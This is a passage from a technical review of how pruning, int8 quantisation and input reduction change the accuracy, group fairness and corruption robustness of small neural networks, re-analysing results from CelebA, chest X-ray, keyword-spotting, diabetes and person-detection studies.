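To find out what these images have in common, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine 1,230 photographs without knowing which were PIEs. Participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of PIEs and 9% of the other images. They found several objects in 59% of PIEs and 40% of the others. Labeling the image required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, for 44% of PIEs and 9% of the others. Blurred or otherwise damaged pictures were about equally common in both sets.

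Some of the "forgetting" is therefore harmless. If a photograph shows both a paddle and a canoe, a network that switches from one label to the other has not become worse at recognizing objects. The finding that PIEs account for most of the accuracy loss is also less informative than it sounds, because PIEs are by definition the only images on which the majority's answer changes.

### Noise does more damage than blur

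Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned networks on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test set with added blur, noise, fog and other damage.

| Test images | Accuracy, unpruned | Accuracy at 90% sparsity | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 76.7% | 72.6% | 4.1 |
| Changed contrast | 42.3% | 38.0% | 4.3 |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 64.1% | 5.4 |
| Pixelation | 57.3% | 51.3% | 6.0 |
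| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 43.8% | 30.8% | 13.0 |
| Impulse noise (stray extreme pixels) | 42.2% | 25.3% | 16.9 |

Hooker and colleagues report each loss as a percentage of the unpruned network's accuracy on the same images, which gives 40% for impulse noise and 10% for contrast. The losses are clearer in percentage points. Pruning reduced accuracy about as much on high- or low-contrast images as on undamaged ones, so it did not make the network noticeably more sensitive to contrast changes. It did make the network more sensitive to impulse noise, and noise is common in images from a doorbell camera at night. At 70% sparsity, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on images with impulse noise and by 1.7 points on undamaged ones.

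Hooker and colleagues also used ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that other researchers selected because networks misclassify them. Accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, which is a relative drop of 60% but a difference of about 40 photographs. They report no results on either collection for quantised networks.

### Errors by gender and age

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, applied the same method to groups of people. They trained ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million weights, to identify blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by gender, age and appearance. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity from 30% to 99% and tested two int8 conversions. Accuracy fell from 94.73% to 94.07% at 90% sparsity, 93.39% at 95% and 90.98% at 99%.

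The table gives average error rates before pruning and at 95% sparsity. A false positive is a person the network wrongly labels blond, and a false negative is a blond person it misses.

| Group | All errors | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Younger people | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
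| Older people | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that false positives rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. They connect the difference to the training data, in which blond men make up 0.85% of the photographs and blond women 14%. But other figures in the same table support the opposite conclusion, that women were affected more. Women's overall error rate rose by 1.8 percentage points and men's by 0.6, and false negatives rose by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men. In relative terms, the overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both.

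The result for age is firmer, because results worsened more for older people on all three measures. Their overall error rate rose by 2.05 points, compared with 1.06 for younger people, so the gap between the groups grew from 0.56 to 1.55 points. Among older men, the false positive rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%.

The largest unfairness in the table was there before pruning, though. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men.

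### Is int8 gentler than pruning?

In the 2019 study, Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven damage than heavy pruning. The counts for CelebA fit that conclusion. The two int8 conversions produced 404 and 414 images with a changed majority, compared with 555 at 30% sparsity and 3,229 at 90%. (The 2019 study gives that last figure as 16% of the test images, which cannot be right. The networks got about half of these images wrong, which would alone produce an error rate of 8%, but their overall error rate was about 6%. The counts are still useful for comparing methods with one another.)

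On ImageNet, whether pruning or int8 quantization does less uneven damage depends on whether the networks are matched by accuracy or by size. Converting weights and activations to int8 and pruning to 30% sparsity each left accuracy at 76.46%, and pruning changed fewer classes (68 against 119). But int8 storage makes a network four times smaller, while 30% sparsity removes less than a third of its weights. The nearest match in size is 70% sparsity, which changed 372 classes. An engineer who has to fit a network into a fixed amount of flash should therefore expect less uneven damage from int8.

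*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons that also found pruning riskier than quantisation in language models. As an exception to the general concern about pruning, it cites a study of speech models in which deleting whole rows of weights reduced bias. Neither Hooker study settles whether pruning is riskier than quantisation for demographic groups, because the 2020 study gives error rates by gender and age only for pruned networks.

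### A study that found little added bias below 90% sparsity

Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also used ResNet-18 and CelebA but got a more reassuring result. They trained most of their networks to predict all 40 CelebA labels at once, including "smiling", "big nose" and "wearing necktie". They pruned to between 80% and 99.5% sparsity and repeated each experiment with five seeds. Accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% at 99% sparsity, probably because the unpruned network overfitted its training data.

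Their main measure is bias amplification, which shows whether a network exaggerates a link between a trait and a group. Suppose 100 people in the test set have a trait, and 80 of them are men. If the network assigns the trait to 100 people, 84 of them men, bias amplification is 0.84 − 0.80 = 0.04.

| Sparsity | Bias amplification, gender | Bias amplification, age | Uncertain predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
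| 0% | 0.017 | 0.006 | 13.9% |
| 80% | 0.018 | 0.007 | 17.2% |
| 90% | 0.021 | 0.007 | 18.6% |
| 95% | 0.024 | 0.009 | 20.7% |
| 99% | 0.034 | 0.010 | 25.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.040 | 0.015 | 27.6% |

These are averages over the predicted traits. Bias grew slowly up to about 90% or 95% sparsity and faster after that. Iofinova and colleagues also tried keeping only one weight in every eight, and found that bias related to gender increased only slightly. Some microcontroller software can exploit similar regular patterns.

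They trace the added bias to uncertainty. They call a prediction uncertain if the network gives the trait a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and the share of such predictions doubled as sparsity rose from 0% to 99.5%. In these cases the visual evidence for the trait is not decisive, so the person's apparent gender can change the prediction. Most of the images whose majority prediction changed after pruning were ones the unpruned network was already uncertain about.

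Networks trained to predict a single trait were more biased before pruning than networks trained on all 40. For "oval face", bias amplification for gender was 0.15 in the unpruned single-trait network and 0.04 in the unpruned 40-trait network. Pruning then added almost no bias to the single-trait networks. This matters for small devices because they usually run a network that does one job. Learning 40 traits at once may make a network develop a richer description of a face, an advantage that single-trait networks lack and that extreme pruning seems to undo.

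This study and the 2020 one disagree partly because they measure bias differently. The error rates in the 2020 study imply that about 93.2% of the blond people in the test set are women. Among the people whom the unpruned networks labelled blond, about 94.6% were women, which gives a bias amplification of 0.014. At 95% sparsity, the share fell to about 93.2% because the networks wrongly labelled more dark-haired men as blond, and bias amplification fell to roughly zero. Bias amplification can therefore fall even when errors rise for one group.

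Iofinova and colleagues tested two countermeasures. The first adjusts the decision threshold for each trait. At 99.5% sparsity, pruned networks predict the rarer answer only about 81% as often as it occurs, compared with 90% for the unpruned network. Lowering the threshold until the network predicts that answer as often as it occurs reduced bias amplification at every sparsity and almost eliminated it at sparsities up to 90%. This would suit a microcontroller well, since it changes one stored number per output.

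The other countermeasure replaces the pruned network's predictions with human labels on the cases that the unpruned parent found most uncertain. Labeling the most uncertain 5% reduced average bias amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and labeling 10% reduced it by 35%. The method works only for inputs that someone has seen in advance, so it can help a company label a fixed photo archive but not a doorbell camera that films new visitors.

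### Rare labels and demographic groups

Studies of uneven harm often conflate rare labels with demographic groups. A rare label is an answer that seldom appears in the training data, such as an uncommon disease. A demographic group is a set of people for whom the network must give the same answers as for everyone else. A keyword spotter trained on equal numbers of recordings of ten words has no rare labels, but those recordings may include few speakers with a particular accent.

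The evidence on rare labels is stronger. For *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 on each of two large collections of chest X-rays and then deleted the smallest weights. Average performance held up until about 60% of the weights were gone. Beyond that, performance generally fell first and most on rare diseases. The rank correlation between how common a disease was and how much pruning it could withstand was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other. The five rarest findings were 3 to 15 times as common among the images most affected by pruning as among the rest.

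Holste and colleagues also asked six radiologists to judge 240 of the X-rays. The radiologists rated the affected images as somewhat harder to diagnose and lower in quality, but the differences were not statistically significant.

*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) is a replication that extends the finding to four other pruning methods. It tested them on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using ResNet-50 and the 8-million-weight DenseNet-121 with three seeds each. Performance on rarer conditions generally declined earlier and further under every method. However, the least common finding in the X-ray test set appears in only 55 images, so the results for single diseases are imprecise, and training more networks would not remove the error that comes from such a small test sample.

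Iofinova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained ResNet-18 to recognise 182 kinds of animal in wildlife photographs. The average score, which weights every species equally and counts both missed animals and false alarms, was 50.1% both without pruning and at 90% sparsity, then fell to 43.7% at 98%. On photographs from cameras also used in training, scores fell considerably for species with 6 to 50 test images but hardly changed for those with more than 50.

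Text classification is an exception. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) carried out 9,840 training runs using BERT, a language model, and a BiLSTM, a smaller recurrent network, with eight pruning methods and 30 networks per setting. In the two collections that had many classes and allowed several per document, PIEs appeared roughly in proportion to each class's size, except in the most frequent classes. The affected texts tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words. This suggests that pruning harms performance on difficult inputs, and that it harms performance on rare diseases because networks find them difficult.

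If that is right, a demographic group of any size is at risk when the network finds its members hard to classify. The CelebA results fit this reading. The published error rates imply that men make up about 39% of the test set, so they are not a small group, and the network classifies dark-haired men very accurately. It fails on blond men, a rare combination even though men and blond hair are each common in the data. An audit by gender alone or by hair colour alone would understate that failure.

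Anyone with a labelled test set can calculate accuracy for each class, but checking demographic groups requires knowing who is in the pictures or recordings. Hooker and colleagues suggested a partial solution in 2020. They rank test images by how many votes change between the two populations of models, which also catches the shift from 30 against 0 to 16 against 14 that the PIE definition misses. People then inspect the highest-ranked images. Traits that were underrepresented in the data were more common among these images, so auditors can use the ranking to find a group that nobody had thought to label.

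Studies of language models have also found social bias after pruning. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) is one example, but its models have 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, far too many for a microcontroller.

### Does longer training remove the effect?

Iofinova and colleagues attribute their better accuracy at high sparsity to longer training and a better pruning method. They trained their 40-trait networks for 100 passes through the data, while the 2020 study's 10,000 steps amount to about 16. They also deleted the smallest weights across the whole network instead of within each layer, predicted 40 traits instead of one, and measured bias differently. Because the studies differ in all these ways, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra training contributed.

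Their single-trait networks were trained for 20 passes, not many more than in the 2020 study, and bias amplification still stayed about level as sparsity rose. So longer training is probably not the main reason for the more reassuring result. The choice of measure may matter as much, given what happens when bias amplification is calculated from the 2020 error rates.

Training after pruning seems to reduce the damage to rare labels but not eliminate it. In Khalid and colleagues' experiments, SNIP preserved performance best. It chooses which weights to delete by estimating their effect on the loss, then trains the remaining network for up to 60 passes. Deleting the smallest weights with no further training led to a sudden collapse in performance at high sparsity. Because the two methods differ in both the choice of weights and the later training, the comparison cannot separate the effects of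 each. Even with SNIP, performance on rare conditions generally deteriorated before performance on common ones.

### What carries over to a network of 40,000 weights

ResNet-50 has about 660 times as many weights as the MLPerf Tiny keyword spotter, and ResNet-18 about 300 times as many. Pruning closes much of that gap. At 99.5% sparsity, where Iofinova and colleagues found the most bias, ResNet-18 keeps about 58,000 weights, not many more than the keyword spotter's 38,600. But the surviving weights are scattered through wide layers, and the network still needs about 145 million operations per picture. A small dense network has a different structure and may learn different things, so the result doesn't show that every network of this size is biased.

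MobileNetV1 is the network in these studies most similar to a microcontroller model, since the MLPerf Tiny person detector is a quarter-width version of it. Iofinova and colleagues found the same trends in the full-width network as in ResNet-18, but at somewhat lower sparsity. At 99% sparsity its accuracy fell and all their measures of bias rose sharply, and at 99.5% it performed too badly to analyse. This supports the expectation that networks with less spare capacity degrade at lower sparsity.

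Some evidence also goes against that expectation. In Tropeano and colleagues' experiments, the BiLSTM was less sensitive to pruning than the much larger BERT. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, their best pruning method produced PIEs on 3% of examples for BERT at 20% sparsity and 13% at 90%. For the BiLSTM, it produced them on 6% of examples at both levels, which looks more like disagreement between training runs than an effect of pruning. A weaker network may have learned less that pruning could remove. Similarly, in the wildlife experiment, scores for species with five or fewer test images were so low without pruning that pruning could hardly lower them.

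If small networks behave this way, a compressed network could show no added harm compared with its parent and still serve a group badly. Engineers would need to check each group's error rate as well as how much compression changed it.

The large-network results are mildly reassuring about ordinary int8 conversion, since it produces close to the same number of PIEs as retraining alone. They don't prove that conversion is safe for small networks, because rounding can affect compact designs much more strongly, as it did Rane's converted phone networks.

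Repeating the experiment with networks small enough for a microcontroller would take little compute. Ninety keyword spotters would have about 3.5 million weights in total, a seventh as many as a single ResNet-50. Thirty would be uncompressed, 30 would be int8, and a second uncompressed 30 would be used to measure how much two populations disagree by chance.

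## Experiments on microcontroller tasks: who the small models fail

*Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022) reports a similar experiment on keyword spotters, but with pruning instead of int8. It covers 17,280 networks trained on five speech datasets in four languages, and another 12,168 made by pruning. The networks differed in choices that an engineer has to make anyway, such as the audio sample rate and the architecture. The study compared how well each network worked for men and for women.

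### Pruned keyword spotters

Their score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Unlike accuracy, it gives no credit to a network that always picks the most common word. From the scores they calculated what they call reliability bias:

reliability bias = sum over groups of |ln(group's score / overall score)|

Suppose a keyword spotter scores 0.80 overall, 0.84 for men and 0.76 for women. The reliability bias is the sum of |ln(0.84/0.80)| = 0.049 for men and |ln(0.76/0.80)| = 0.051 for women, which is 0.10. When one group scores above the overall score and the other below, this sum equals the logarithm of the ratio of the better score to the worse one, so a bias of 0.10 means the better-served group scores about 11% higher. The bias would still be 0.10 if men and women swapped scores, so it doesn't show which group is worse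 off.

Pruning to 20% or 50% sparsity changed accuracy and bias little, but higher sparsities, from 75% to 90%, made both worse. At 90% sparsity and the smallest learning rate tested, the median MCC fell by more than 0.5 and the median bias rose by 0.18. In the example, that rise would take men's score from 11% above women's to 32% above.

That rise may not reflect a serious unfairness, because the measure can rise a lot without the scores moving further apart. If pruning hurts both groups equally, so that the overall score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 and the groups stay 0.08 apart, at 0.34 and 0.26, the bias goes from 0.10 to 0.27. That is nearly the whole of the reported rise.

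A keyword spotter that has lost 0.5 of its MCC is also useless to everyone and would fail even the most basic accuracy test. The danger is a network that still passes but has become less fair, and the researchers found little sign of this at moderate sparsity.

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. If it is very small, the remaining weights can do little to make up for the missing ones, so some of the damage at 90% sparsity is probably due to poor retraining. An engineer can fix that by retraining with a higher learning rate, which doesn't make the network larger or slower on the device. Small networks may also have fewer redundant weights. The much larger ResNet-18 lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on CelebA at the same sparsity.

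Even before pruning, sample rate and architecture can affect how much a keyword spotter's performance differs between men and women. An engineer who stops at 50% sparsity has more reason to check those two choices than the pruning itself. At 90% sparsity, the learning rate is the first thing to check.

### Int8 and age in a very small network

*Embedded Trustworthy AI for Healthcare* (Tompea, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested int8 conversion, which the keyword-spotting study left out. The smaller of its two networks has only 221 parameters. It takes eight facts about a woman, such as her age and blood glucose, and predicts whether she will develop type 2 diabetes within five years. The data cover 768 women of Pima heritage, whom Tompea split into a younger and an older half at about age 29. The main fairness measure is the gap between the halves in detection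 rate, the share of women with diabetes whom the network flags.

Int8 had no practical benefit at this size. The file grew from 2.93 KB to 3.10 KB because the extra information an int8 file needs took up more space than int8 saved on the 221 numbers. Predictions took 0.079 milliseconds instead of 0.012. Tompea timed both versions on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with a full operating system, so the timings are weak evidence of speed on a microcontroller.

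Tompea also added random noise to the training records as a rough stand-in for privacy protection. A noise level of 0.5 typically shifts a measurement by half of that measurement's standard deviation.

| Training noise | Detection gap, 32-bit | Detection gap, int8 | Accuracy, 32-bit | Accuracy, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 points | 16.2 points | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 75.4% | 74.1% |
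| 0.1 | 19.2 | 24.5 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.0 | 27.9 | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 36.9 | 74.9% | 71.9% |

According to the thesis's abstract, int8 made fairness up to 67% worse. That figure comes only from the last row, where the gap grew from 22.1 to 36.9 points. Without noise, int8 narrowed the gap slightly, and at the lowest noise level it made no difference.

Tompea explains this with the margin argument. Fewer of the younger women have diabetes, so more of the network's positive predictions for them lie close to the cut-off. This is plausible, but the thesis doesn't compare the two halves' margins.

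The samples are also very small. Tompea divided the women into ten parts and tested on each in turn, after training on the other nine. Each test therefore used about 77 women, of whom roughly 27 had diabetes. If 8 of those 27 were in the younger half, detecting one more or one fewer of them would change that group's detection rate by 12.5 points. If Tompea calculated a gap for each test and averaged the ten, differences in either direction would count as positive. With that split, even a perfectly fair network that found 70% of the cases in both halves would then show an average gap of about 15 points by chance. The gap measured without noise or compression was 17.7 points, barely more than that.

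The 36.9-point gap is harder to dismiss as chance. The int8 gap also widened with every increase in noise, which random scatter would not usually produce. But the same women appear in every row of the table, and Tompea used a single random seed, so the five rows are not independent evidence. An uncompressed logistic regression, a simpler model without hidden layers, had gaps between 14.1 and 17.4 points at the same noise levels, with no consistent trend as noise increased.

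At most, int8 quantization may have harmed one group in a tiny network that Tompea deliberately trained on noisy data and that doesn't need compression.

### The larger hospital network

The second network has about 155,000 parameters and predicts whether a diabetes patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Converting it to int8 shrank the file from 613 KB to 158.5 KB and made predictions on the Raspberry Pi 3.6 times faster. Accuracy stayed at 88.2%, and the gap in detection rate between patients under 65 and older ones narrowed from 4.1 percentage points to 1.6.

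Tompea suggests that larger networks have smoother decision boundaries, which rounding disturbs more evenly. Another explanation is that the data are imbalanced. Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, used the same 101,766 hospital records and report that 88.84% of the stays did not lead to readmission within 30 days. A program that always answered "no" would therefore be more accurate than Tompea's network, and it would have no gap between the groups because it would detect nobody in either.

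The int8 version may have scored as fairer only because it flagged fewer patients. The other fairness figure fits this explanation, since the gap between the two age groups in how often they were flagged fell from 0.8 percentage points with the 32-bit network to 0.4 after conversion. Testing the explanation would require each group's detection rate, but the thesis gives only the difference between the two rates.

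The task is also hard. Salim and Ibrahim's best model reached an AUC of only 0.664 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing. A network trained on inputs that predict the outcome so weakly is a poor test of how compression affects fairness.

### Moving the decision threshold

Tompea's preferred remedy is to change the decision threshold, the probability above which the network flags a patient. This requires no extra memory or retraining. On the Pima data, averaged over the two kinds of model and all noise levels, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the detection gap from 15.2 points to 12.4. Accuracy fell by about one point.

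The results at the thresholds in between make this less convincing. The gap was 13.8 points at a threshold of 0.3, then 14.3, 15.2, 20.8 at 0.6, and finally 12.4. The fairest setting is therefore next to the least fair one. The 0.6 threshold also gave the highest accuracy, so an engineer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would have chosen the least fair setting.

Tompea also picked the best threshold on the same patients used to measure its benefit, with no separate validation set, which makes the benefit look larger. The gap of 15.2 points at the usual threshold doesn't match the thesis's other tables, whose figures for the uncompressed models at that threshold average about 17.7, a discrepancy almost as large as the improvement.

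Even if the improvement is real, the device may now miss more cases, because a higher threshold flags fewer people and can only lower the detection rate or leave it unchanged. Equal detection rates are of little use in a screening test if they result from missing more cases in both groups. Tompea reports how accuracy changed but not how many cases the stricter threshold missed.

Iofinova and colleagues' threshold adjustment is safer here because it bases the number of people flagged on how often the trait really occurs.

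### Person detectors

Finding out whom a person-detecting doorbell or light switch misses takes a large test set. Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) built one for person detection, the standard camera task for microcontrollers, as part of *Wake Vision*, a collection of almost 6 million photographs. Labellers rechecked the validation and test images for about $7,000, and an estimated 2.2% of those labels are still wrong, compared with 7.8% in the older Visual Wake Words collection.

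The test set has 16 subsets based on people's perceived gender and age, their distance from the camera, the lighting, and whether the image contains a depiction of a person, such as a painting. Banbury and colleagues trained three networks on each collection and averaged their F1 scores. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of people detected, and a perfect score is 1. The table omits the subsets for medium distance, normal lighting and images without depictions of people.

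| Subset | Trained on Wake Vision | Trained on Visual Wake Words |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Men | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Gender unclear | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Young people | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Middle-aged people | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Older people | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Age unclear | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Close to the camera | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Far away | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Dark images | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Bright images | 0.82 | 0.82 |
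| Depictions of people | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The scores for women and men differ by only 0.02 in the first column, so an audit that compared only those two groups would have found almost nothing wrong. The detectors also do as well on older people as on young ones. They do worse on people who are far away and on those whose age or gender the annotators couldn't make out, presumably because those people were small, turned away or partly hidden.

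The low score for distant people results partly from how the training data was chosen. Wake Vision excludes people who fill less than 5% of the picture from its training photographs, while the older Visual Wake Words sets the limit at 0.5%. Networks trained on Visual Wake Words scored 0.08 higher on distant people. Banbury and colleagues also tried the lower limit, but found that it disproportionately hurt performance in other settings.

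Most of the paper compares training sets, but an appendix isolates the effect of compression. Banbury and colleagues converted a detector to int8 and ran it on the same subsets. No F1 score changed by more than 0.004, which is a twentieth of the difference that the choice of training data made for distant people. Only 276 test images show older people, so for that group a change of 0.004 amounts to about one image.

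This is the most direct evidence in this section on ordinary int8 conversion, and it is reassuring. Banbury and colleagues say it contradicts the earlier CelebA work on compressed models, and suggest that detecting a person may be an easy task. The contradiction is smaller than it seems because the CelebA study published error rates by gender and age only for pruned networks. The appendix also gives no count of flips.

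The network behind the table, a quarter-width MobileNetV2 that takes 224×224-pixel images, is too big for most microcontrollers. Its weights fit, at about 411 KiB of flash, but its activations need more than 1.2 MB of working memory, about ten times what a typical chip has. Banbury and colleagues also trained much smaller detectors, using 8-bit quantisation-aware training. The smallest fits in 8 KiB of flash and 19 KiB of working memory and classified 70.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the MobileNetV2. The team published only overall accuracy for the smaller detectors, so their results don't show whether a detector that fits on a cheap chip loses those 14 points evenly across groups of people.

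### Savings on the input

Besides compressing the weights, engineers fit networks on a chip by shrinking the input, either recording sound at a lower rate or taking smaller pictures. Shrinking the input deserves at least as much suspicion as compressing the weights, because the network can't recover information discarded before the first layer, and some people's pictures and voices contain less of that information to begin with.

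Banbury and colleagues trained one series of MobileNetV2 person detectors with picture sizes from 64 to 256 pixels on a side and another with different numbers of channels. The two ways of saving computation looked about equally good by overall accuracy, but reducing the picture size did far more harm to the detection of distant people. A person who fills 5% of a 96×96 picture covers about 460 pixels, roughly a 21×21 square. In a 64×64 picture, the same person covers only about 205 pixels, and training cannot restore the lost detail.

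Banbury and colleagues also tested greyscale pictures, which take a third of the memory of colour ones. Performance dropped disproportionately on bright images, so a camera facing a sunny street would lose more than the average test result suggests.

Sound has a similar trade-off. A recording sampled 8,000 times a second takes half the memory of one sampled 16,000 times, but it can't represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Consonants such as "s" have much of their energy above that limit, and that energy tends to be at higher frequencies in women's speech than in men's. This may be one reason the sample rate affected men and women differently in the keyword-spotting study.

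### One-bit faces

Butt, Qayyum and colleagues (2023) reduce the input most drastically, in *Towards secure private and trustworthy human-centric embedded machine learning*. They trained a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers to recognise seven facial expressions in AffectNet, a collection of face photographs. Quantising the network itself lowered average accuracy only from about 96% to 95%, whether they used 16-bit floating-point numbers or either of two 8-bit methods. The 8-bit files take up 0.55 MB, which fits in the flash of a typical microcontroller.

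They then reduced the input pictures to between 1 and 4 bits per colour value. At 1 bit, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. The original network got only 37% of the 1-bit pictures right. Further training that included such pictures raised this to 66%, and raised accuracy on 2-bit pictures from 64% to 84%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 5 points.

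To test fairness, Butt and colleagues sorted the test photographs by hand into dark and light skin, and separately into men and women. Each sorting covered more than 5,000 pictures. Accuracy fell for every group as the pictures got coarser, but at 1 bit it fell most for dark-skinned faces, and more for men than for women. They report the group results only in charts.

Butt and colleagues attribute this result to differences in contrast. Suppose the edge of a mouth separates values of 0.45 and 0.55 in one face, and 0.20 and 0.26 in another. After rounding to 1 bit, the first edge separates 0 from 1, while the second disappears because both sides become 0. Butt and colleagues measured contrast across their photographs and found it generally lower in the dark-skinned faces. They add that lighting or background could also be influencing the result, which is a reasonable caution because the same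 face has less contrast in a dim room.

Butt and colleagues compared groups only for coarser inputs, never for coarser weights, so these results don't show that int8 networks are biased against dark skin. The finding applies to designs that reduce each colour value to far fewer than 8 bits. Ordinary cameras already produce 8 bits per colour value, so a normal int8 network loses little or nothing at its input.

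Coarse inputs did make the networks more robust to one kind of attack. Butt and colleagues attacked the networks with changes of up to 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ordinary pictures, each of the three attacks cut the accuracy of both the parent and its compressed versions from about 91% to 0%. With strongly quantised pictures, accuracy under one of the attacks rose to about 50%. At 1 bit, rounding erases a change this small unless the pixel is very close to 0.5. So the setting that best protected the network against tampering was also the worst for dark-skinned people, and a team that tested only robustness would have chosen it.

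### Wrong labels hurt small networks more

Some of the unevenness starts in the training labels, before compression. Banbury and colleagues trained person-detection networks of different sizes on labels to which they had deliberately added errors. About 6.8% of the original labels were wrong. To raise this to 15%, they flipped roughly 9.5% of all labels at random, slightly more than the difference because a flip occasionally corrects a wrong label. The smallest network lost at least 1.3 points of accuracy and the largest 0.5. They flipped a new random set of labels on every pass through the data, so no single mistake was repeated consistently. Real labelling errors are the same on every pass, and Banbury and colleagues expect them to do more harm.

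Real labeling errors aren't random. The labels in Wake Vision come from Open Images, a larger collection in which a machine proposed what each picture contains and people checked many of the proposals. If the machine overlooked someone, the later steps were unlikely to add that person. The people it overlooked were probably the ones who were hard to see, so a detector trained on these labels learns to report no one when a half-hidden figure is at the back of a room. Banbury and colleagues did not test whether small networks learn this error more than large ones do, but their result with random errors gives some reason to expect it.

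A quarter-width MobileNetV2 trained on the larger, sloppier set of labels was 4.1 points less accurate than one trained on the smaller, cleaner set. Distillation, in which both models learned from the outputs of a full-width teacher instead of the labels, shrank the difference to 0.17 points. The teacher had learned from the cleaner set, so good labels were still needed to train it.

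## Stress tests with corrupted and unfamiliar inputs

Cameras and microphones in daily use rarely produce data as clean as a test set. Lenses fog up, fans hum in the background, and image sensors add grain in dim light. Researchers imitate these conditions by corrupting a standard test set in controlled ways.

### The benchmarks

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test photographs. Three add noise, four add blur, four imitate weather or changed brightness, and four imitate digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each is applied at five severities, giving 75 damaged copies of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the small CIFAR-10 pictures. For keyword spotting, researchers have damaged recordings with audio software that adds noise, cuts out bands of frequencies or stretches the recording in time.

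PACS tests a larger change in the inputs. It contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. A network trains on three of these styles and is scored on the fourth.

All of these tests only approximate real conditions. For example, the fog in ImageNet-C comes from a formula, so a model's score on it is only a rough guide to how the model would perform on a foggy street.

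### How much of the loss comes from compression?

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, tested quantised image classifiers on ImageNet-C. Their 8-bit MobileNetV2 got 72.7% of ordinary pictures right and 32.4% of corrupted ones, a fall of 40.3 points. That looks alarming, but its 32-bit parent fell from 72.6% to 33.2%, or 39.4 points. Compression accounts for less than one point of the fall. The general calculation is

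extra fall = (compressed network's fall) − (parent's fall)

where each fall is accuracy on ordinary inputs minus accuracy on corrupted ones.

Ratios and percentage points can lead to different conclusions. Reducing one version of ResNet-18 to 2-bit weights and activations lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points on ordinary pictures and 9.5 points on corrupted ones, a difference of only 0.7 points. Xiao and colleagues instead divide the accuracy each network loses to corruption by its accuracy on ordinary pictures. This share rose from 54% to 63%, and they conclude that corruption hurts the 2-bit network far more. Points are the clearer measure here too, because they show how many more pictures the device gets wrong.

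### Two studies of pruning that seem to disagree

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how many weights they could remove from a network before its accuracy fell more than 0.5 percentage points below that of the unpruned network. They measured this limit separately on ordinary and moderately corrupted images. They pruned in rounds, and after each round they retrained the network for as long as the original training had taken.

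| Network (training data) | What they removed | Sparsity tolerated, ordinary pictures | Sparsity tolerated, corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Weights | 85% | 67% |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 65% | 55% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | Weights | 98% | 81% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 85% | 66% |
| WRN-16-8 (CIFAR-10) | Weights | 98% | 96% |
| WRN-16-8 (CIFAR-10) | Filters | 86% | 76% |
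| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | Weights | 86% | 64% |

The last column averages over kinds of corruption that gave very different results. ResNet-20 tolerated about as much pruning on pictures damaged by JPEG compression as on ordinary ones, but almost none on pictures with added noise. The test is strict, though, and a loss of 0.6 points is enough to fail it. ResNet-20's extra loss of accuracy reached about 2 points when Liebenwein and colleagues removed weights and 3 points when they removed filters. Unfortunately, removing filters is the kind of pruning that microcontrollers can easily use.

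On pictures with added random noise, pruned ResNet-20s agreed with their parent more often than a separately trained ResNet-20 did, which is somewhat reassuring about flips.

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, report that pruned networks can match or beat their parents on corrupted pictures. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, pruned them to between 50% and 95% sparsity, and repeated each setting five times. They compared three families of pruning method:

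- Traditional methods delete small weights gradually during training, or all at once at the end, with some retraining to recover accuracy.
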